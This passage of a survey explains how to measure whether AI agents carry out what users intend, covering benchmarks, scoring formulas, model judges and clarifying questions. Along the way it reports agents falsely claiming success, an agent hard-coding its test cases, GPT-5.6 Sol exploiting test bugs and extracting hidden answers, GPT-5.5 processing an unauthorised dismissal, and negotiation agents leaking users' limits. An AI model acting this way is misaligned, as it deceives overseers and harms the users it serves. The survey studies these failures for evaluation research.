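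| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |

About 51% of the gain came from the better model itself, with the prompts unchanged. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts once they saw what the model could do. Their prompts were 24% longer but had almost the same share of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably descriptive.

The third row shows why a researcher should vary both the words and the agent. If the longer prompts described the target better, they reduced the articulation gap, but DALL-E 2 could not use the extra detail. The interpretation and execution gaps then grew by nearly as much, so the score barely changed. Someone who tested only DALL-E 2 might have concluded that the longer prompts were no more informative. Some of the adaptation may also have been phrasing that happened to suit DALL-E 3 and would not have helped an ideal reader.

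For a third group, GPT-4 rewrote the prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, without the participants' knowledge. This removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, because the rewriting often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. Without a target picture to compare against, the loss would have been easy to miss, since an embellished image can still look good.

Because the experiment assigned people their goals, they didn't have to work out what they wanted. They couldn't discover on the third attempt that they preferred a different picture, or rely on an assistant who already knew their taste. The experiment mainly tests whether people can describe something they can see. It may therefore understate the articulation gap for someone looking for a flat, whose goal is still forming, and could overstate the gap for someone describing her own kitchen, which she knows much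 better than a stock photograph.

### Asking afterwards

Researchers can also let people choose their own goals and ask someone whether the agent met them. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, introduced an early method of this kind, the Standardised Test Suite. In a simulated playhouse, one player gives instructions, such as "take the ball from the shelf", and the other carries them out. The team chose 160 scenes from recordings of human pairs. Each test replays a scene up to a set point and then lets the agent continue. Outside annotators watch the video and mark the first moment of success or failure.

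Every agent therefore faces the same situations, which doesn't happen when people test agents live. In live tests, people gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which makes the scores hard to compare. Replayed scenes took less than a sixth of the human time that live testing did and ranked agents in much the same order. The rank correlation with live testing was 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order), compared with 0.64 for scripted tasks that a program scored. Annotators were close to 90% accurate on reference videos.

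The player who gave the instruction does nothing after the agent takes over, so the agent can't get answers to questions. The annotators know only what they can see and hear in the scene. They would probably accept the cheapest ticket for the flight request, because they know no more about the traveller than the agent does. They can judge whether the agent understood the wording of an instruction and carried it out, but they can't detect an articulation gap.

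Users can, at least in principle, say whether an agent did what they intended. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked people who used the coding agent OpenHands on their own projects to give it up to five stars each time it stopped work. The roughly 15,000 users rated only about 5% of interactions, and the average rating was 4.07. Ratings had a weak positive correlation (0.12) with pushing the code to a repository, a sign that the user accepted the work.

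The ratings sometimes disagreed sharply with benchmarks. GPT-5 outperformed Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users gave Claude higher ratings on four of the seven matching types of work. For writing code from scratch, GPT-5 was 19.0% ahead on the benchmark and 17.9% behind in the ratings. Chen and colleagues required only 35 ratings for each type of work, so some of these differences may be noise.

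Training a model to predict ratings for the unrated sessions, and using the real ratings to correct its errors, narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40%. The correction is valid only if rated and unrated sessions are alike, but rated sessions contained noticeably more messages from the user. Other differences were small.

A pleased user's high rating is a poor guide to fidelity when she can't see what went wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often users miss such problems by giving 36 people written briefs for short programming tasks. In some tasks, the coding agent produced a "silent defect", which broke a requirement but passed the visible checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants still left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence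 at four or five out of five.

Confidence was almost as high when people missed a defect as when they fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent longer when they caught it, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. A survey that asks users what they checked may therefore be more useful than one that asks only whether they are satisfied.

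The seven advanced programmers also resolved more of the silent defects than the six beginners did (57.1% versus 16.7%), while experience with agents made no detectable difference. These groups are small, but if beginners do overlook more faults, an agent could serve them worse than experts and still get the same rating from both, which would be a serious problem for comparisons between users.

Agents can add to the problem by reporting success when they have failed. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of when to trust model judges, describes a customer who wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to purple, size small. The agent told him that both changes were complete, but one order had not changed. A human panel still gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. In Li and colleagues' tests with simulated users, the agent's final reply did not match the outcome in 45% of the information tasks that lost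 points and 26% of the action tasks. In a subset of the action tasks, satisfaction was higher when the agent's report was false.

More supervision does not necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people supervising agents that operated a computer. On one of the three tasks, ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. Many participants reviewed only the final result, or investigated only if something in it looked odd.

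The timing of the question also affects the answer. A traveller might give five stars when her ticket arrives, then regret the booking a month later in the airport. Or she might learn from the results page that £40 would have bought a one-hour connection, and mark the agent down for missing an option she hadn't considered. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom realised only when something went wrong that they had stopped checking. One noticed after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Asking users at delivery and again after they have lived with the result would catch some late discoveries, but finding out whether their goals had changed would require a record from before the work began.

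### Writing down the conditions first

That record can be a list of conditions that a program can check. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses its title as the term for translating an informal request into such conditions, mainly for software. Its example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user may expect 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, while another may expect 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number gone. A condition that each number in the result must appear exactly once in the original list rules out the first reading. Conditions can be as simple as one example of the right output, or detailed enough for a program to prove that the code meets them for every possible input.

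The conditions can themselves be wrong, either by rejecting programs that do what the user wants or by accepting programs that don't. Lahiri describes a way to test for both before anyone has written the program:

1. Collect inputs with their correct outputs. The conditions should accept every pair, and any pair they reject shows that they would exclude a correct program.
2. Change each correct output into a wrong one. The share of altered outputs that the conditions reject shows how well they exclude wrong programs.

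In the flight example, the traveller's conditions might be a layover under two hours, arrival on Friday and no paid extras. If she would also accept the five-hour layover, these conditions wrongly reject an acceptable booking. The second test uses four altered copies of a good booking: one with a different day, one with a paid extra, one with a longer layover and one with an airport 60 miles from her destination. The conditions reject the first three but not the fourth, so they score 75%.

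Experts can miss such gaps. GPT-4 wrote conditions for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The conditions required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled them "strong", but an empty result satisfies them for any pair of lists. Adding a requirement that every shared element appear in the result fixed the problem.

The second test gives a percentage because many requests have more than one correct answer. For example, the shared elements 4 and 5 can come in either order. Lahiri's *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) explains that a yes-or-no test of whether the conditions determine a single output would give good conditions a score of zero. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by writing tasks with only one right answer.

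Researchers call the two properties soundness and completeness, but disagree on which is which. For Lahiri, sound conditions accept correct behaviour and complete ones reject incorrect behaviour. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reverses the terms. *SpecRL* (2026) measures both properties against what an existing program does instead of what the user intends, so conditions that exactly describe a faulty program would get a perfect score. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking both how the terms are defined and what the conditions were measured against.

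All of these tests still need the user, because only she can confirm that the "correct" outputs are correct. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that if the user left a requirement out of her written description, comparing the description with the conditions will not reveal the omission.

The TiCoder system looks for some of these omissions by asking the user about examples. It generates several programs from a request, finds inputs on which they disagree and asks whether a particular output is right. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep repeats. Lahiri reports that in a study of 15 professional developers, correct evaluation of AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

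This should help people who can recognise a wrong answer more easily than they can state a rule. A traveller who would never mention layovers can still say whether she would accept an eleven-hour one to save £40. But TiCoder asks only about cases where its candidate programs behave differently. If a similar system for flights failed to account for her expiring passport in any of its proposed bookings, it would not ask her about it.

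Asking the questions can also change the behaviour a researcher wants to measure. Someone who has just answered a question about layovers is more likely to mention them in her instruction. To measure the articulation gap, a researcher should record the instruction first, then agree on the conditions with the user, and keep those conditions from the agent while it works. The method also suits some tasks better than others. Lahiri notes that most of the evidence comes from small, self-contained functions, whereas real software has side effects and complex dependencies. Conditions would be even harder to write for a letter that has to sound like its author.

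### What each method can detect

All of these methods measure some combination of gaps, so finding where a loss occurred requires a second comparison. Jahani and colleagues ran the same prompts on two models. The user and an outside annotator could also both grade the same run against a full record of the agent's actions. If the annotator passes it and the user fails it, the loss probably came from something the user didn't say. The entries below for realism, cost and repeatability are rough judgements.

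| Method | Realism | Cost | Repeatability | Gaps it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal in words, check of the final state (τ-bench) | Low: simulated customer, one right answer | High to write tasks, low to run them | High | All three combined, but little of the articulation gap |
| Assigned picture, computed similarity (Jahani and colleagues) | Medium: real people, someone else's goal | Medium: paid participants, automatic scoring | High once the prompts are on file | All three combined; replaying prompts helps to separate the user's part from the model's |
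| Outside annotators, replayed scenes (Standardised Test Suite) | Medium: real instructions, no dialogue after takeover | Medium: annotators watch every run | High | Interpretation and execution combined |
| User's rating after the work (Chen and colleagues) | High: own goal, own project | Low per rating, but few users respond | Low: users and tasks keep changing | All three combined, if the user notices the loss |
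| Conditions agreed before the work (Lahiri) | Medium: own goal, which the questions may alter | High for the user, low to check | High once the conditions exist | All three combined, within what the conditions cover |

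## Formulas for scoring intent fidelity

Once researchers have settled what a user wanted, they have to turn a finished run into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the traveller who hates long layovers wants five things: the right date, the right airport, a layover under two hours, her name as it appears in her passport and no paid extras. If an agent gets four of them right, one formula gives it 0, another gives it 0.8, and a third gives it a score that depends on which one it missed.

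### One point for each goal

The simplest score gives the agent one point if it achieves the user's goal and nothing if it doesn't. The OECD's *Agent Goal Accuracy*, an entry in a metrics catalogue run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, defines it as

agent goal accuracy = goals achieved ÷ total goals

If an agent books flights for ten travellers and seven get what they wanted, it scores 0.7. The OECD does not vet or endorse the metrics it lists, so the entry is useful only as a definition.

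The score is easy to explain, but it treats an unwanted £5 seat charge and a ticket to the wrong city as equal failures. Like other completion scores, it doesn't show whether the agent misread the goal or failed to carry it out. It also can't be more accurate than the written goal it is based on.

### Scoring each requirement

A more informative approach is to check the requirements one by one. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, report two scores of this kind. For N instructions, where instruction i has Cᵢ requirements and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the agent met requirement j and 0 if it didn't:

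requirement success rate = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ ÷ Σᵢ Cᵢ

whole-instruction success rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ Πⱼ cᵢⱼ

The product in the second formula is 1 only if the agent met every requirement. The two scores can differ widely. If an agent meets each of the traveller's five requirements 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, its requirement score averages 90%, but it meets all five only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. That figure would be 90% if the failures always happened together and 50% if they never coincided, so you can't tell from the requirement score alone how often the agent meets every requirement.

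IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, made requirement-level scoring standard. A program can check each of its requirements, such as a minimum of 500 words in an email or the use of certain keywords, and its instructions average about 1.5 requirements each. AgentIF uses the system prompts of 50 real agent applications, and its instructions average 11.9 requirements. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval but met only 58.5% of AgentIF's requirements. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest requirement score on AgentIF, 59.8%, and met every requirement in 26.9% of instructions.

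If a model met each of 11.9 requirements independently 59.8% of the time, it would follow the whole instruction about 0.2% of the time, so the failures must be heavily concentrated in some instructions, partly because some have far fewer requirements than others. Multiplying average success rates is a poor way to predict how many users will be satisfied, so researchers need to count complete successes directly.

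These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones still often fail to meet every requirement. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Programs checked an average of 12.7 criteria per task. The best of 30 configurations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every criterion in 36.2% of trials.

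Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were almost level under strict scoring, at 21.9% and 21.5%, but rose to about 46% and 32% when the scoring allowed one missed criterion. Panavas and colleagues still defend the strict score, because the missed criterion is often an approval or a hold that the company needs. That is reasonable for their tasks, but a user may well prefer an agent that narrowly misses to one that fails badly.

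Weights offer a compromise:

weighted score = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ ÷ Σⱼ wⱼ

If the traveller gives her layover a weight of 6 and everything else a weight of 1, a long layover reduces the score to 0.4 and an unwanted extra reduces it to 0.9. A misspelt name also reduces it to 0.9, even though the airline may refuse to let her board. Weights can't capture a failure that makes the rest worthless, so the formula needs a gate, a condition that sets the whole score to zero when the agent breaks it.

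A high requirement score can also come from habit. If the traveller says "no paid extras" to an agent that never buys them, success doesn't show that the instruction had any effect. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on tasks with a rule withheld to see what the agents did unprompted, and used their own judgement for rules where they lacked such evidence. They calculated accuracy separately for rules that go against the agents' habits.

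All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that go against habit than they did overall. This comparison understates the gap because the overall score includes those same rules, which supply just over half of the verdicts. The average gap between these rules and the rest is about 12 points. Part of that gap may exist because rules that go against habit are also harder in other ways.

If a traveller wants no extras and the agent books none, its fidelity score for her should be the same whether it followed her instruction or would have skipped extras anyway, because she is served equally well. The distinction matters more for a traveller who wants extra legroom. If the agent is tested mainly on people who want what it does by default, its overall score will overstate how well it would serve him.

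### Succeeding every time

A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this with τ-bench, called pass^k. It is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeded in s of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(s, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. A benchmark then averages the estimates over its tasks.

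Suppose an agent books the right flight in six of eight runs. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the 75% success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average, because an overestimate of the success rate raises the result more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

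The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With only two failures in eight runs, any four runs must include a success, so pass@4 is 100%. The same eight bookings can therefore yield 21%, 75% or 100%, depending on the formula. One success in four may be enough for code that a person will test before using, but it isn't enough for a ticket that the agent pays for on each attempt.

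The measure can distinguish between agents with the same success rate. An agent that always succeeds on three-quarters of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^4 of 75%, while an agent with a 75% chance of success on every task has a pass^4 of 32%. The first is easier to use because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

The estimate is very noisy when there are few runs. In the example, one more success would have raised pass^4 from 21% to 50%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 7%. Consistency also doesn't guarantee fidelity, since an agent can pass a badly chosen check every time. Every run uses the same wording, so the result may not hold for someone who phrases the request differently.

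### Performance on unseen cases

A developer can also tune an agent until it passes the cases used to test it. *AgentSWE*, which commissions coding agents to build other agents, addresses this by scoring what they deliver on cases they have not seen. It defines fidelity as

F = V × E[μ(x, y)]

The gate V is 1 if the delivered agent meets the non-negotiable conditions, such as launching properly and changing only the files it is allowed to change, and 0 otherwise. The function μ grades from 0 to 1 how well outcome y satisfies the requirement in case x. The expectation averages over the cases the requirement covers and over repeated runs, since the same agent may do well in one run and badly in another.

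Suppose a travel company commissions a booking agent and tests it on six new requests. The agent scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. If V is 1, its fidelity is the average of these scores, 0.5. If the agent had altered the company's payment system without permission, its fidelity would be 0. If it averaged 0.9 on the examples available during development, the difference between development and unseen fidelity is 0.4.

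The best of the five models in the main comparison averaged 19.1 out of 100 when building agents from scratch and 31.6 when adding features to existing ones. Of the 50 agents built from scratch, 20 scored zero. Eleven of the 50 had finished development with scores of at least 90 but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One agent had its two development cases written directly into its code.

Overfitting, where the builder tailors the agent to its examples, doesn't account for all of that drop. The unseen cases are also harder, because the two development cases cover only a small part of each requirement and the six unseen ones were designed to test what the examples leave out. Choosing the runs with the highest development scores also selects some that were just lucky. The comparison is fairer for the tasks in which builders tuned a working agent, because both sets of cases came from the same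 pool. In those tasks, the average gain was 13.1 points on development cases and 1.8 on unseen ones. Luck probably contributes to this gap too, because the benchmark kept whichever version had done best in development.

The average doesn't show what kind of failure occurred. In 58% of the traced runs of agents built from scratch, the agent failed a gate, nearly always because it crashed or ran out of time. A low score in this part of the benchmark therefore often means the software didn't work at all. Results also varied a lot between attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol built one agent three times under the same conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5, so a ranking based on one build per task is weak evidence.

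GPT-5.6 Sol also drafted the task materials and graded the agents built from scratch. This could have favoured its own work, although it came third of five on those tasks. A more basic limit is that the formula measures fidelity only to the written requirement. If the travel company forgot to mention passports, an agent that ignores them loses no points, so the score doesn't reflect the articulation gap.

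### Separating interpretation from execution

Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentionNav*, scored interpretation and execution separately for a simulated robot that has to find an object. The request never names the object. Someone might say "I need something to warm this food", for instance, when the target is a microwave. The benchmark has 500 such requests, each phrased in four ways. Three models attempted all 2,000 versions, with these average results:

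| Question | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Did the robot identify the right type of object? | 48.3% |
| Did it come within 2 metres of the target at any point? | 68.7% |
| Did it finish within 2 metres? | 24.9% |
| Did it finish within 1 metre, with the target in view? | 5.5% |

The difference between the first and third figures, 23.4 percentage points, is not a reliable measure of how often a robot understood the request but failed to carry it out, because a run can succeed on a later measure without succeeding on an earlier one. More robots came near the target than identified it, presumably because some passed it while looking for something else. Others may have finished in the right place by luck. Researchers would need to directly count the runs in which the robot understood the request and then failed.

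In a better test, Qian and colleagues gave one model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the name of the object instead of the indirect request and kept everything else the same. The share of runs that finished within 2 metres rose from 28.0% to 44.8%. They had already removed requests that more than one object in the scene could satisfy, so a very good reader could in principle have worked out the target. The 16.8-point gain therefore comes mostly from removing interpretation errors. The 55.2% of runs that failed even when the robot knew its target are execution failures.

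Even so, the model misread the request more often than the 16.8-point figure suggests. It identified the right type of object in only about half of its runs. If it had moved perfectly, and a wrong object were worth nothing, those misreadings would have lowered its score by about 50 points. Naming the object raised the score by much less because many of the corrected runs then failed for other reasons. The benefit of fixing one step depends on how well the others work, so a team that improved the robot's navigation first would gain more from better interpretation afterwards.

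Average success varied little with phrasing, from 23.9% for casual requests to 26.7% for formal ones. But only 5.6% to 9.6% of requests, depending on the model, succeeded in all four phrasings. Some of this inconsistency may be due to chance, and repeating each phrasing several times would help show how much.

### Scoring conduct as well as outcome

An agent can get a good result by means that the user would have refused. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tests for this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which agents negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated user. The benchmark takes five duties from the law on how human agents must treat the people they represent. Three of them enter the main score:

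faithful success = correct outcome × loyalty × authority × confidentiality

Each term is 1 or 0. The outcome is correct if the agent reaches an agreement within the user's limits, or walks away when no such agreement exists. The agent breaches loyalty if it accepts terms worse than the user's limit, authority if it takes a step that needs her permission without asking, and confidentiality if it reveals her sensitive facts, the weaknesses in her position or the limit itself. The benchmark reports the other two duties, candour and diligence, separately.

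In one episode, an agent sought a credit from an internet provider for a user. It asked for $165 but added that she would need at least $145, her private limit. The company settled at exactly $145. A score based on agreements would count this as a success, even though the agent had weakened the user's bargaining position by revealing her limit.

Liu measures that cost with a second formula:

surplus = (v − r) ÷ (v* − r)

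Here v is the value of the deal, r is the user's limit and v* is the best deal a faithful agent could get. A careful agent that followed fixed rules averaged a surplus of 0.70. When it added one sentence revealing the user's limit, its surplus fell to 0. This drop is close to a worst case because the benchmark's counterparty always exploits a limit it learns, whereas language models often fail to.

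Across 17 models, 48% of agreements breached at least one of the three duties. The share ranged from 18% for one of Google's Gemma 4 models to 96% for a very small Qwen model. Models that reached more agreements also tended to have more faithful successes (rank correlation 0.90), so counting agreements would rank these models in roughly the right order. But a user would learn little from the count about whether her agent had behaved properly.

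Scoring conduct alone would have the opposite problem, because an agent can avoid most breaches by achieving nothing. An agent programmed never to concede committed no breaches but reached faithful success in only 13% of scenarios, mostly those where walking away was right. One set of added instructions reduced a Qwen model's breaches but also cut its agreement rate from 59% to 26% and its faithful success by 7 points. Multiplying outcome and conduct avoids rewarding agents for achieving less, but it treats every breach as equally serious, so revealing that the user is in a hurry lowers an agent's score as much as revealing her Social Security number.

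The leading commercial systems may do better than these rates, because the models tested all had openly available weights and ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The rates may also be inaccurate, because programs detected the disclosures by looking for particular facts and phrases, and Liu did not check those programs by hand.

Panavas and colleagues judge an agent's conduct by the traces it leaves. About 28% of their criteria forbid something. In one task, the agent has to add three exit interviews to a calendar that already holds 283 events, and it fails unless the calendar ends up with exactly 286. In another, a vice-president orders an immediate dismissal, but under the handbook only two named people can give such orders. In one trial, GPT-5.5 searched for their authorisation, found none and processed the dismissal anyway. It would have passed a check that tested only whether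 it had carried out the request.

How a formula treats an agent's conduct can change a result more than the difference between models does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model can keep running. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

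| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. When scoring intent fidelity, it is natural to count the attempts as failures, because whoever set the task had excluded the methods they used. The resulting 11.3 hours still isn't a good estimate of what the model can do, because it might have solved some of the same tasks with permitted methods. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so that option isn't neutral.

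METR also believes that how instructions are worded can affect how often a model cheats. Where the rules were unclear, some apparent misconduct may be part of the articulation gap. Evaluators who publish only one number should at least say how they treated runs with apparent misconduct, and preferably report the violation rate as well.

### Whether the grader is right

Programs can count calendar events but can't easily judge whether a letter sounds like its author. For qualities like this, researchers usually write a rubric, a list of criteria that may carry different weights, and have a model judge apply it. Model judges took part in 86.8% of the verdicts in Harness-IF and graded all the agents that AgentSWE's builders created or edited, except for runs that had already failed a gate. Such scores depend on whether the rubric contains the right criteria and whether the judge applies them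 correctly.

One way to find criteria is to start from people's complaints and praise. Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLibra*, do this in three steps:

1. A language model splits each person's comments into separate points and links each point to something the agent did.
2. Another model groups similar points into metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.
3. A model judge marks each run as good, bad or not applicable on every metric. A metric's score is the number of good marks divided by the number of good and bad marks together.

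They then test the metrics against people's comments:

coverage = points in the comments that a mark matches ÷ all points in the comments

redundancy = good or bad marks that match no comment ÷ all good or bad marks

In one example, an agent had to find and save a recipe with chicken and quinoa. A person complained that the recipe lacked the right ingredients but noted that the agent had found it efficiently. One of the judge's four marks matched the complaint. None matched the praise, because the judge had marked efficiency as not applicable. Coverage was therefore 1/2, because one of the person's two points was matched, and redundancy was 3/4, because three of the four marks matched neither point.

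The best sets of metrics covered from 60% of the points (for simulated social conversations) to 88% (for web tasks). They included faults that earlier expert lists omitted, such as poor search strategy and poor final summaries. The metrics also seem to track task success. When Zhu and colleagues revised an agent's prompts to improve its metric scores in a puzzle game, its success rate rose by about 20%, even though they had not optimised for success.

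When comments are the standard, a mark that nobody commented on adds to redundancy even if it is correct and important. People don't comment on faults they fail to notice, such as the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. In the social conversations, AutoLibra produced no separate metric for keeping secrets, although experts had included one. Zhu and colleagues argue that its broader metrics often capture the same behaviour, but a user whose agent revealed her limit during a negotiation would probably want that failure reported separately. In all but one of the test settings, the comments came from five of the paper's authors rather than from people using the agents for their own purposes.

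To check the judge, Zhu and colleagues asked people to review 40 of its outputs in each of five settings. The reviewers marked 92% as fully correct on average, from 85% for social conversations to 100% for one set of web tasks. These figures are encouraging but probably somewhat high, because the reviewers saw the judge's answer before approving or rejecting it. People who grade a run from scratch may disagree with the judge more often. Even where all 40 outputs were marked correct, the true error rate could be about 7%.

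Raw agreement can be high for uninteresting reasons. If agents meet 90% of requirements, a judge that passes everything will agree with an accurate human grader 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0. By contrast, two sets of annotations classifying 100 of IntentionNav's requests into four types agreed 91.0% of the time. Their kappa was 0.86 because agreement by chance is much less likely with four types.

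Small errors by a judge also add up when a run passes only if it meets every requirement. Suppose a judge is right about each requirement 95% of the time and its errors are independent. If an agent meets all 12 requirements of a task, the judge will pass all 12 only 54% of the time. This is a good reason to use programs for strict scoring where possible, as Panavas and colleagues did, and to report requirement-level scores when only a judge can do the scoring.

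If people have graded a sample of the same runs, researchers can correct the average. Let a be the share of good runs that the judge passes and b the share of bad runs that it passes. Then

true success rate = (observed pass rate − b) ÷ (a − b)

Suppose the judge passes 95% of good runs and 15% of bad ones. An agent with an observed pass rate of 63% then has a true success rate of 60%, and an agent with an observed rate of 31% has a true rate of 20%. The judge's errors raise the weaker agent's score by 11 points and the stronger agent's by only 3, so the two look more alike than they are.

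The correction works only if a and b are the same in the sample as in the remaining runs and people graded the sample correctly. The human panel in *GAUGE* gave a fairly high rating to a false report of success, and a judge trained to agree with that panel would have learned to make the same mistake.

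## When the agent should ask, assume or act

An agent that isn't sure what a user wants can ask her, choose an interpretation and tell her about it, or just start the task. A good question can close part of the articulation gap, but it takes the user's time and attention, and an agent that asks about everything saves her little work. The right choice depends on how unsure the agent is and how serious a mistake would be.

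### What a question is worth

Suppose a user has booked tables for both lunch and dinner on Friday, and tells her agent to "cancel my table on Friday". The agent thinks there is a 70% chance she means lunch and a 30% chance she means dinner. Cancelling the right table scores 1, and asking her first lowers the score by 0.1. If both restaurants have long waiting lists, the agent can't undo a wrong cancellation, which scores −2. (A negative score means she would have preferred the agent to do nothing.) If both have plenty of free tables, the agent can rebook after a wrong cancellation, and the result still scores 0.6.

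The value of asking is the expected score after the answer, minus the expected score from acting now, minus the cost of the question. In the notation used for the flight example, with a for the user's answer and k for the cost:

value of asking = E[V(m, c, a)] − V(m, c) − k

| | Long waiting lists | Free tables |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel lunch now | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 |
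| Ask first | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Value of asking | 0.8 | 0.02 |

*Value of Information* (2026), a framework for communication between people and agents, gives a rule for when to ask and when to act. The agent estimates the value of each question it could ask, picks the best one, and acts once no remaining question is useful enough to justify the burden of asking it.

Users who send the same words can differ in what they probably mean and in how much harm a question or a mistake would do. If a user often cancels lunch, her history might make the agent 95% sure that she means lunch. With long waiting lists, asking would still be slightly better (0.90 versus 0.85), but with free tables the agent should cancel lunch without asking (0.98 versus 0.90). Someone in a meeting may find a question twice as annoying, which would raise the penalty for asking to 0.2. An agent that is 70%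 sure should then act without asking if it could easily repair a mistake. An agent with one fixed rule about when to ask will therefore suit some users better than others.

Before subtracting the burden of asking, a perfect answer is worth 0.9 with waiting lists and 0.12 with free tables. These values equal the articulation gaps, so no question can be worth more than the gap it might close. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of how people decide whether to ask, calls the same quantity expected regret and models people as more likely to ask a clarifying question when it is higher.

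Real answers are less reliable. If the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking is worth 0.6 with waiting lists and 0.86 with free tables. The agent should still ask when it can't undo a mistake, but when it can, acting is now slightly better than asking.

An agent can also learn what the user wants by acting and letting the user correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares this approach with asking first. Acting first suits drafting an email, because the user can read the draft before it is sent, but it doesn't suit sending one. If the agent states its assumptions, the user can see what it guessed and correct it more easily.

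An agent may need to ask because it doesn't know what the user wants, or because it knows exactly what she wants but lacks her permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) covers both reasons. In its framework, a question has no information value if the answer can't change what the agent believes, what it is authorised to do or how good its options are.

Designers can train a model to ask useful questions without estimating all these values. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, did this with a small model that asks questions for agents in a version of τ-bench where customers start with vague requests. They rewarded each question according to how much more likely the customer's true goal became after the answer:

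reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)] ÷ length of the goal

The simulated customer revealed details only when a question was specific and relevant, so that the model couldn't earn the reward with generic questions.

Without a clarifying model, the agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks, averaged over the shop and the airline. With an untrained clarifying model, which asked 4.2 questions per task, success fell slightly, to 14.9%. It fell further, to 13.2%, with a model that Deng and colleagues trained to score well with a judge of question quality. The model trained on information gain asked only 1.3 questions per task and raised success to 17.8%. That gain is small, about two more tasks out of 115 at the shop and one or two out of 50 at the airline, but the results suggest that questions that look good are not necessarily useful.

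The reward also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. In the restaurant example, a perfect answer provides about 0.88 bits of information whether or not the agent can rebook, but the answer's value differs between the two cases by a factor of more than seven.

### Tests that delete details

To test whether agents ask at the right time, researchers need requests that they know to be incomplete. They usually create them by deleting details from complete tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) does this to half the tasks in two existing benchmarks. WebShop-Clarification, an online shopping test, removes words such as "black" and "leather" from these tasks but keeps the product type and price limit. ALFWorld-Clarification, a test of household chores, removes either the object or its destination, leaving requests such as "put a mug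 somewhere".

He then scored the decision to ask with three measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests, and recall is the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

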